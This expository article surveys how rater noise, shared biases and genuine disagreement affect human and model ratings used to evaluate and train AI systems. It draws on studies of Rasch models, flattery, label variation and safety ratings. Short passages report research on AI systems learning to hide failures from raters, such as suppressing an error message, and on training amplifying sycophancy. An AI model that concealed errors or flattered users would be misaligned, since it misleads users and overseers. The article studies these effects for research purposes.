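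With a large pool of raters, researchers can use agreement rates to detect even deliberate collusion. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for raters whose agreement with everyone else does not fit the Dawid–Skene model. With K labels, their method needs more than K² honest, independent raters, so at least ten for three grades. It divides the raters into two groups, but to tell which group is honest, the researcher must either have one trusted rater or assume that most raters are honest. That assumption may fail with doctors, because those who share an outdated belief could easily be the majority.

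### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose raters can judge only whether an answer sounds accurate, and 85% of accurate answers and 15% of inaccurate ones do. The three raters correctly judge how an answer sounds 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Their average products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the calculation gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but their real accuracies are 78%, 71% and 64%.

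The ratings would be the same whether the impression were right 95% of the time or 50%. A noise model estimates a hidden label that makes the raters' mistakes independent, and "sounds accurate" meets that condition perfectly. With a thousand more raters, the researcher would know almost exactly how each answer sounds but would still have the wrong label for 15% of the answers.

Training a classifier at the same time does not solve this. The guarantee from Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't cover errors that depend on the item, such as those raters make when an answer's wording makes it sound accurate. The classifier can therefore learn to predict whether an answer sounds accurate instead of whether it is accurate.

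Candidate sets have the same weakness. Suppose 10% of answers contain a mistake that no rater recognises, and on the rest each rater independently ticks the true label 80% of the time. The union of the raters' sets then contains the true label for 72% of answers with one rater, 89% with three and 90% with ten, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 90%.

Raters can also share a distractor. If everyone always adds "partly" when an answer is accurate, the ambiguity degree is 1, as in the earlier vaccine example. Pooling can bring the degree close to 1 even when raters are independent. If each rater adds "partly" to 30% of accurate answers, the union of five raters' sets contains it 83% of the time, and the union of ten contains it 97% of the time. A higher cut-off lowers this rate, but it doesn't help with a distractor that everyone always adds.

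### Strictness needs an anchor

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has long dealt with examiners who mark too strictly or too leniently. A standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to human and language-model ratings of summaries. For two neighbouring ratings c and c + 1,

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

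Here θ is the quality of the output, ρ is the rater's strictness, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from rating c to the next one. If δ and τ_c are zero and an output has quality 1, a rater with strictness 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher rating as the lower one. A rater with strictness 1 is equally likely to give either.

The formula depends only on the difference between quality and strictness. If we add 1 to every output's quality and 1 to every rater's strictness, the predicted ratings stay the same. Good outputs with strict raters can therefore produce the same data as poor outputs with lenient raters. Researchers can choose a zero point by convention, such as by setting the average strictness to zero, but if all the raters are too lenient, this makes leniency the standard. To determine the actual level, they need an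 anchor, such as outputs of known quality.

Even the differences between raters are identifiable only if the raters' work overlaps. If a strict doctor rates only chatbot A and a lenient doctor rates only chatbot B, A's lower scores could be due to either the doctor or the chatbot. Similarly, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits the model to people and language models separately, so the resulting strictness values can be compared within each group but don't show which group is stricter.

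In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) tested the method on 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. In the raw averages, a model called T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters who had scored one of these two models were unusually strict, and one of these raters used mostly the middle of the scale.

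The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each source separately and could not estimate a joint model that included source as a factor. Separate fits can be compared only if their zero points match. Some raters' estimated strictness also varied between sources, whereas a simple correction assumes that it is constant.

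Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use human ratings as an anchor for comparing language models. They started with social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hateful content. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from those ratings, then added nine language models as raters on the same scale. All nine reported hateful features more readily than the median person. This comparison takes the human scale as given, so it can't show whether people report such features too rarely.

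A single strictness value per model did not fully describe its bias. Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each combination of model and group that a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 corrections were statistically significant. All nine models, for example, reported hateful features in comments targeting Muslims more readily than their general strictness predicted. Reversing the order of the questions also changed the ratings of four models significantly. For one of them, it cut the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by 46%.

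Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed these problems. On the question about violence, the language models' ratings had high agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, yet the estimated thresholds between the answer options were out of order, which suggests that the five-point scale was not working properly.

### Flattery, length and tone

Raters of AI outputs seem to share some biases. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. More recent experiments have measured how flattery changes ratings.

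In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in one study read hypothetical conversations, and those in another talked to an AI system themselves. In both studies, they rated flattering replies 9% higher in quality on average than the other replies, with estimated differences of 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97) and 0.46 points (0.27 to 0.66). Participants also said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering system again.

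*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an AI system. Participants gave the objective version an average respect rating of 3.66, significantly below the other three, while the most flattering version got 4.47. Participants were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinion after talking to the objective version than after the ordinary one. The estimated odds were five times as high, though the confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 13.6.

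More flattery doesn't always produce higher ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) presented replies about conflicts at work and in private life, ranging from critical to extremely flattering. People rated neutral or supportive replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when the replies became openly flattering. In both 2026 studies, people marked down the least supportive replies, but the results differ for the most flattering ones. The difference could come from the tasks or from how obvious the flattery was. A correction that subtracts a fixed amount for each degree of flattery would fit the other study's results much better than this one's.

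The evidence on length is weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest relationship in preference data between a reply's length and its chance of being chosen. Positive emotions such as joy were also slightly more common in the chosen replies.

A preference for longer answers is also hard to classify as a bias. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which studies legal work, notes that good legal answers may need to be long because they cover exceptions and details. One of its adjustments assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Suppose experts prefer the excellent answer 80% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter. Averaging the two on the log-odds scale gives an adjusted preference of 71%. If the longer answers won because they covered more exceptions, this adjustment removes the effect of real quality along with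 any bias.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that an assertive style affected how many factual errors people noticed. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, warns that the site's users may favour longer or more confident replies, or ones with more emojis, even when the information is no better. The paper doesn't measure these effects, and it notes that they are difficult to separate from genuine preferences.

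### Errors that raters do not see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed a related problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If raters see only part of what an AI system does, training on their ratings can reward the system for hiding failures or making its work look better than it is. For example, a coding assistant might suppress an error message instead of fixing the error, and every rater who sees only the final screen would then give the same mistaken rating.

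Raters can also overlook obvious errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. Participants who liked AI left more wrong suggestions uncorrected. Those who disliked it changed more correct ones, but were more accurate overall.

Participants also made significantly fewer corrections when the form required them to supply the right answer for each suggestion they rejected. If a developer gave everyone this form, the raters would all share this bias, so checking whether they agree wouldn't reveal it.

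*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could have a similar effect, for instance if the workers who rate chatbot replies also moderate disturbing content. If stress pushes many raters' preferences in the same direction, averaging their ratings won't remove the effect. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data yet.

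### How training magnifies a small bias

Even a small bias in the ratings can have a large effect on a chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training makes a chatbot more agreeable if the reward model scores replies that endorse the user's belief higher on average than replies that don't.

Suppose two replies are equally good, but raters choose the flattering one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering reply's reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. A common training objective is to maximise reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the original chatbot. The chatbot that best meets this objective multiplies the original odds between two replies by e^(reward difference/β). If β is 0.05 and the original chatbot gave both replies equally often, the trained one gives the flattering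 reply 98% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that prevents this increase while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. To use it, developers must identify which replies endorse the user's belief and make allowances for those that agree because the user is right.

### Hidden context in preference data

Raters may disagree because of factors the dataset does not record. One may want a short answer and another a thorough one, or one may be judging helpfulness and another safety. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these factors hidden context. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines the different contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others.

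Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The comparisons come out as follows:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If every pair is equally common in the data, a reward model gives B the highest score, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without reply C, A would have the highest score. The ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on which other replies the developer included.

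If both groups apply the same standard and one of them is mistaken, hidden context is a source of error, but if they want different things, there may be no common truth to recover. The percentages in the table would be the same in either case. They would also be the same if each rater used the first order 60% of the time and the second 40%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide distribution can signal to a developer that hidden context may matter, but it doesn't show what the context is or whose preference should count.

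### Treating difficult items as outliers

When a bias affects only some items, a model can treat those items as outliers. *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) assumes that each rater has one confusion matrix for most items and departs from it on a few.

One rater is not enough, because a flexible classifier can reproduce even that rater's unusual mistakes, and then no item looks like an outlier.

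Several raters make outliers visible because ordinary items produce only certain combinations of probabilities. Take the three raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and consider how likely each is to say "accurate":

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Inaccurate answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Inaccurate answer that misleads raters 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
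| Inaccurate answer that misleads everyone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If an answer is accurate in only some cases, its probabilities are a weighted average of the first two rows. The third row is not such an average, so the method can detect that item. The fourth row is identical to the first, so no method could detect the fourth item from the ratings.

In practice, each rater gives at most one label per item, so the method must estimate these probabilities partly from similar items. The proof requires outliers to be a minority. It also requires either sufficiently varied items or both near-specialists and some clear examples of each label. Without help from similar items, each item needs more labels. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) models an item's labels as repeated draws from a mixture and concludes that C classes require at least 2C − 1 labels per item, or five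 for three grades.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method, COINNet, on 2,514 photographs labelled by 100 crowd workers, whose average error rate was 43%. COINNet reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the next-best method. On the LabelMe images, its lead was only 0.4 percentage points. For every method, the researchers chose the arrangement of the hidden labels that gave the highest accuracy, which a developer without true labels could not do. The photographs with the highest outlier scores looked confusing, whereas a chatbot answer with a well-hidden mistake may look ordinary to every rater.

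### Items with known answers

The most direct remedy for rater bias is to include items whose answers can be checked without raters. Unit tests can check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof.

Items with known answers can resolve the ambiguities in the earlier examples. On 400 such items, raters 1 and 2 would both be wrong on about 28, compared with about 8 if their mistakes were independent, so we could tell which pair shares mistakes. We would also see that the raters who judge only how an answer sounds are right 78%, 71% and 64% of the time, not 90%, 80% and 70%.

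But the known answers must be correct. Keddie and colleagues simulated a reference test that detected only 65% of ill patients. Treating it as perfect made the other tests look much worse at recognising healthy people, because ill patients whom they detected but the reference test missed counted as false alarms.

Unit tests can cause the same problem. Suppose half of the programs are faulty and the tests miss 35% of the faulty ones. A human reviewer flags 65% of faulty programs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, independently of the tests. If the developer assumes that every program that passes the tests is sound, the reviewer's false-alarm rate appears to be 24%. The developer might then give less weight to a reviewer who is finding real faults. A proof checker is much more reliable about the steps of a proof, but it doesn't check that the formal statement means the same as the original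 question.

The results also may not transfer to other tasks. A rater who finds faults in code may still fall for flattery in medical advice. Unit tests also don't determine where "partly accurate" begins, so developers can't use them to calibrate raters' strictness on that scale. For medical answers, a developer could ask specialists to research a sample thoroughly, but the specialists may share a bias too.

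### Recording more about the raters

Another remedy is to add covariates to the model, which are recorded facts about the rater or the working conditions. With the data from *Bias in the Loop*, for example, a researcher could let the error rates depend on the rater's attitude towards AI. This helps when raters with different attitudes judge the same items. However, the ratings alone would show only that the groups differ. The researchers could tell that the sceptics were more accurate only by comparing the ratings with known answers.

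According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit breaks, workload and previous tasks. A model also cannot estimate the effect of a covariate that does not vary. If every rater works long shifts, there are no rested raters to compare them with.

Developers can measure the effect of a tendency that all raters share by randomly varying the conditions under which they rate. They could randomly assign raters to short or long shifts, or show half of them a version of a reply without its flattering opening. The difference between the groups' ratings would then measure the effect of shift length or flattery. Any effect of flattery on ratings of factual accuracy is a bias, but when rating overall helpfulness, some raters may reasonably count encouragement as part of a good answer.

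## Testing whether disagreement is error

Many ratings, such as which of two replies is more helpful, have no known correct answer to compare them with. So to find out whether raters made mistakes, researchers have to study the raters' behaviour, for example whether they stand by their answers when they see the item again.

Disagreement in which no rater made a mistake is called human label variation, and it comes from different defensible readings or values. Barbara Plank introduced the term in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), and preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Rating indeterminacy can also arise within a single rater, but the tests below mostly concern differences between raters.

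### What each explanation predicts

Suppose one doctor calls a chatbot's answer accurate and another calls it inaccurate.

| Test | If one doctor made a mistake | If both judgements are defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Ask many more doctors | One grade usually wins clearly | The votes can stay divided |
| Improve the instructions | Disagreement falls if the doctor had misread them | Disagreement falls only if the new wording decides the disputed point |
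| Ask the same doctors again later | The mistaken doctor often changes the answer | Both stand by their answers |
| Compare many items | Mistakes scatter, apart from differences in skill | The same people keep agreeing with one another |

None of these tests can settle whether a disagreement is an error. A doctor who has never heard of a drug interaction will give the same wrong answer every time, and doctors who share a bias will keep agreeing with one another. A doctor may also change an answer because two grades seem equally good. The tests are therefore better at distinguishing passing slips from stable judgements than at showing which judgements are true.

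### Adding more raters

Disagreement that persists among many raters could still be error. If each rater errs 20% of the time, about 20 of 100 raters will be wrong, the same share as expected among five. A more specific test comes from the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that a rater's error rates depend only on an item's true label. If that is right, all items with the same true label should divide a given pool of raters in about the same way.

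ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item, allows a rough check of whether disagreement is error. Its raters did natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) analysed 3,113 of its items. In one, the first sentence says tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the second says some are very unhelpful. The raters gave 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. Another item, about whether the musicians are the most important part of a show, got 76 votes for neutral.

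If "neutral" is the true label of both items, the two shares should differ only by chance. Chance moves each share by about 5 percentage points, but they differ by 27. A noise model can fit these votes only if its error rate varies from item to item.

Raters may disagree more on some sentences because those sentences are harder to reason about. Choi tested one version of this idea using words such as "not", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence in ways that are easy to get wrong. These words explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement, though other kinds of difficulty may matter more. ChaosNLI contains only items on which three of the five original raters agreed, so its votes are more divided than those on ordinary items.

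### Asking raters to judge their own answers

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators look again at items they had already labelled. First, four annotators, all computational linguists or students of the subject, labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs.

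At least a month after finishing, the same four people saw all the label-reason pairs for each item, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own reason for it, and as valid for that item if at least one of them still accepted their reason.

One item pairs the statement that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece with the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen "entailment", but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the reason given for it. Another had chosen "contradiction" because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this reason, although two of the others accepted it. All four accepted "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price. "Neutral" is therefore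 the only valid label under the self-judgement rule, but "contradiction" would also be valid if the other annotators decided.

| Labels kept | Number of labels | Labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that at least one author stood by | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

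By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels, or 15%, were errors. Annotators stood by the other 749, but these still don't fit the assumption that every item has exactly one correct label, because at least 249 of them would then be wrong.

The rise in agreement is weaker evidence that the second round removed mistakes. Dropping labels that people reject tends to raise agreement whatever their reasons, and keeping only labels that colleagues accept directly selects for agreement.

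The method also counts a confident mistake as variation. This may matter little for everyday sentences but would matter a lot for medical answers, where a doctor may stand by an outdated belief. The opposite error may occur when an annotator rejects a badly worded reason but still believes the label. The 15% is therefore an estimate of the mistakes that people recognise as their own.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well unpopularity identifies errors. They ranked the 878 labels by how many of the 100 ChaosNLI raters had chosen each one. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Unpopular labels were therefore more likely to be wrong, but most of these 100 were still defended by an annotator. Ranking the labels by the other annotators' judgements instead found more errors, with 47 in the top 100.

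*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted annotators' written reasons for their labels into types and found that annotators who used the same type of reasoning on an item were very likely to give it the same label. This fits the idea that much of the variation comes from people reading the sentences differently, though a shared mistake in reasoning would produce the same pattern.

### Are the differences in the items or in the people?

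Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the VariErr data to study this question. They allow each annotator to have a personal truth for an item:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the shared interpretation of item j, and δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i reads it. If δ_ij is always zero, the single-truth assumption holds. The label an annotator gives also depends on the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits and temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness.

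Chew and colleagues fitted three models, each estimating the odds of an event (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't).

The study counted a label as an error if it differed from the item's consensus label, the one whose reasons the annotators had most often accepted. The odds of error were 9.05 times as high for ambiguous items as for other items (95% confidence interval 7.31 to 11.20). For a typical annotator and an otherwise average item, ambiguity raises the probability of error from about 6% to 35%. Sentence length, shared words and other features of the text made almost no difference once the model included ambiguity. In a version of the model without any of these features, the odds of error varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale.

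The ninefold figure results partly from how ambiguity is defined. An item counts as ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it, and every use of the less accepted label then counts as an error against the consensus. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations, and they treat it as describing where errors cluster rather than what causes them.

This model also includes an effect for repeated "trials", with a standard deviation of 0.22, which Chew and colleagues interpret as variation within a person. But the two trials are two ways of scoring the same answer, and the second counts a departure from the consensus as correct if the annotator later rejected the reason for it. The effect is therefore weak evidence of how much people change from day to day.

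**Errors against the annotator's own later judgement.** Here an error is a reason that the annotator who wrote it rejected in the second round. The standard deviation was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own reasons. An annotator one standard deviation below or above typical would reject about 2% or 21%, while an equally unusual item would change the rate by less than one percentage point. By this definition, ambiguous items had lower odds of error, 0.68 times those of other items (0.50 to 0.92).

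Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement mainly reflects stable differences between people, who see their own answers to ambiguous items as coherent. However, this model measures how often people reject their own reasons, not how much they disagree with each other. A noise model with careful and careless raters would also predict large differences between people in how often they do this. The effect of ambiguity is again partly a matter of definition, because an annotator who stands by an unusual label makes the item ambiguous.

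**Acceptance by each judge.** The third model covers all 7,710 usable judgements of one annotator's reason by the same or another annotator:

log-odds of acceptance = average + labeller effect + judge effect + item effect + pair effect

The labeller wrote the reason, and the judge assessed it. The pair effect measures whether a particular judge accepts a particular labeller's reasons unusually often or unusually rarely.

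| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total | Acceptance rate one standard deviation below and above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% | 76% to 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% | 78% to 96% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% | 86% to 94% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% | 89% to 92% |

These results help explain the second model, which cannot separate careless writing from strict judging when people judge their own reasons. In the third model, the judge has a large effect and the writer has almost none, so the large differences in self-rejection probably come mostly from how strictly people judged in the second round. Two people can understand every item the same way and still differ in how good a reason must be for them to accept it.

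Chew and colleagues think individual truths describe this dataset better than a single truth. The table only partly supports this. They expect labeller and pair variances to far exceed item variance when truths are individual, but here the item variance is four times the pair variance and 47 times the labeller variance. They also treat high labeller variance as evidence of stable personal views, although it could reflect differences in how strictly labellers rate. A mixture of single and individual truths, which they expect in most real tasks, fits better.

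The pair effect comes closest to showing that the same people keep agreeing. But it rests on 16 pairs formed by four people, and in four of those pairs an annotator is judging their own work. Annotators may favour their own reasons, which could produce part of the effect. Two annotators could also agree because they share a heuristic, such as relying too much on words the two sentences have in common. Chew and colleagues make this point and describe their results as evidence toward human label variation, not proof of it.

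### Preferences between chatbot replies

The most detailed study of the causes of disagreement in ratings of AI outputs is by Zhang and colleagues, who examined comparisons in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with three to five raters per pair of replies. They call a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

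Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
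| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different views of what is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Different views of what the AI system can do | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| A reply contains errors or is broken | 14% | 24% |

*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites this study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of such disagreements. That figure seems to come from the last row, which covers errors in the chatbot's replies rather than errors by raters. Two raters may disagree about a reply because one overlooked a false statement, which is a rater error, or because both noticed it and disagree about how much it matters. The table has no category for misclicks, carelessness or guessing, so it doesn't show how common they are.

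The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies instead of asking the raters. If one reply is longer than the other, length is a plausible reason to disagree, but the raters may still have chosen carelessly.

Unstable choices could produce a lot of disagreement even if everyone had the same taste. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would expect if each person had a preferred reply and chose it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Four such people who all preferred the same reply would still not be unanimous on 59% of pairs. The figures of 39% and 24% therefore don't prove that people have different preferences.

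A better test would compare how often raters agree with each other with how often they agree with their own earlier choices. If raters share one preference and make independent errors at the same rate, the two figures should match. If people agree with themselves much more often than with others, they differ in some stable way. The test requires the same people to rate the same items more than once.

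Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2. These pairs are stronger evidence that disagreement is not just error, because random wavering between two similar replies is a less convincing explanation for them.

Reward models mostly fail to distinguish pairs of replies that raters agree on from pairs that divide them. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the average gap between the scores it gave the two replies in a pair. The gap was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. For strongly divided pairs it was 1.34, so the model still scored one reply well above the other. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. The size of the gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying which pairs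 divided raters.

The same happens with automated judges. On MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner in 74% of pairs where raters diverged and 73% of pairs with high agreement. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. It would therefore give a lower score to a chatbot that followed a developer's policy of refusing whenever some users would want a refusal.

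### Where raters draw the line on safety

Safety raters often disagree because they set different thresholds for harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether chatbots' replies to 1,050 prompts were harmful. They agreed on 92.6%, but one marked 161 replies as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that they disagreed on 78 replies, 68 of which only the first person marked as harmful. Random mistakes at equal rates would have split the 78 about evenly. Deciding which person is mistaken would require a written policy on where harm begins.

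Raters with different thresholds can still rank harms in the same order of severity. In *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harms to disabled people, four raters' median severity ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. They agreed much less on individual replies. Pairs of raters disagreed about harmfulness on 27% of 525 replies, and their average kappa was only 0.31.

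*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset, 27.5% of the prompts changed between safe and harmful. Classifiers trained on the new labels did slightly better on other test data, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.811 instead of 0.800. Some of the old labels were therefore probably mistakes, but the gain is too small to suggest that most of the changes were corrections. When the new raters disagreed on the four-point harm scale, they were usually only one step apart.

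### A hundred raters per conversation

In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The conversations came from people trying to provoke unsafe replies. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems.

Some of the ratings were clearly noise. The researchers removed 19 raters (15%) for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which they could detect without knowing the correct answers. The other 104 raters still disagreed, and having so many ratings shows how unreliable the usual small panels are. For example, if 60 of the 104 call a conversation unsafe, about 39% of randomly chosen panels of three would have a majority for "safe".

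Because everyone rated every conversation, researchers can also check whether the same people keep agreeing. *GRASP* (2023) compared agreement within and between demographic groups. It found no association between agreement and age or gender alone, although gender mattered within ethnic groups. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports similarly small effects of group membership on agreement in another dataset. Black raters had an agreement score of 0.257 with one another and 0.230 with everyone else, the largest relative difference for any single age, ethnic or gender group.

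Individuals may still have stable views that these groups don't capture. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate simple model to each DICES rater. A program records which of 483 concepts, such as weapons or drugs, appear in a text, and the model learns which of them lead that rater to answer "unsafe". Researchers can compare the models to see whether raters misunderstood the task, interpreted an unclear policy differently or had different values.

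Consistency alone cannot separate these causes. A rater asked to judge only the chatbot's reply may always judge the user's request as well, giving answers that are stable and predictable but still mistaken. Oesterling and colleagues also note that unclear wording and different values often overlap, because clarifying a word like "offensive" can require choosing between values.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as a risk of harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' recorded traits explained 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Much of the remaining variance could come from personal differences that the survey didn't record, or from inconsistent rating. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data can't separate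 the two. Raters were instructed to use their own values, which encouraged variation that a strict policy might have reduced. The study also covered requests to AI systems rather than their replies.

### Experts with the same training

Expertise doesn't always remove disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health, using a shared scoring guide with five-point scales. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

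The differences had a consistent direction, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points. On one scale, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which means agreement was worse than chance. A large constant gap in strictness can make alpha negative even if raters rank the replies in the same order, so the psychiatrists didn't necessarily have opposite opinions.

The interviews are better evidence of real differences. One psychiatrist put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third focused particularly on culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging their scores erases coherent clinical philosophies. But only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so the study cannot separate the approach from that person's other habits. People can also rationalise when they explain their own decisions, and the psychiatrists' accounts don't show which approach leads to better outcomes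 for patients.

### One peak or two

If raters using a graded scale make small errors around one correct grade, their ratings should form a single peak. Two peaks at opposite ends of the scale suggest that raters understood the item in different ways.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, measure this with an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

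P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the low end, in the middle and at the high end. The index is 1 if half of the raters choose each end, and 0 if one end has no votes. In one example, a comment repeats insulting words that men use for their girlfriends in order to criticise those men. Three raters called it not offensive and two called it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. The first three may have judged the writer's intention, while the other two may have judged the words.

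With so few raters, though, noise can also produce a high index. Suppose the correct rating is "not offensive" and each of five raters independently has a 20% chance of choosing "offensive". About 26% of such items would have an index of 0.8. The index is therefore useful for choosing which items need more ratings, but a high value doesn't prove that opinion is divided.

Zhang and Çöltekin also tested whether a model could predict disagreement from the text alone, using three collections of comments rated for offensiveness, hate speech and toxicity. The best correlations between the predicted and actual variance of the ratings were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31. Disagreement therefore depends partly on the comment, so it can't come only from errors that are equally likely on every comment, though raters may still make more mistakes on difficult ones. The models often underestimated the opposition index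 of the most divisive comments.

### Where the noise reading survives

Treating disagreement as label noise is safest when a fact or a test determines the answer, such as whether a photograph shows a truck or whether a program gives the right output. Raters who disagree on such questions cannot all be right, although the noise model must still allow for difficult items and biases that raters share.

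Safety ratings made under a written policy can also be tested for error, but only where the policy decides the case. A rater who judges the wrong part of a conversation or ignores a stated threshold has made an error. If the policy doesn't state a threshold, its writers have to choose one before anyone can count departures from it as mistakes. More ratings would show how many people favour each threshold, but they wouldn't settle which one the policy should adopt.

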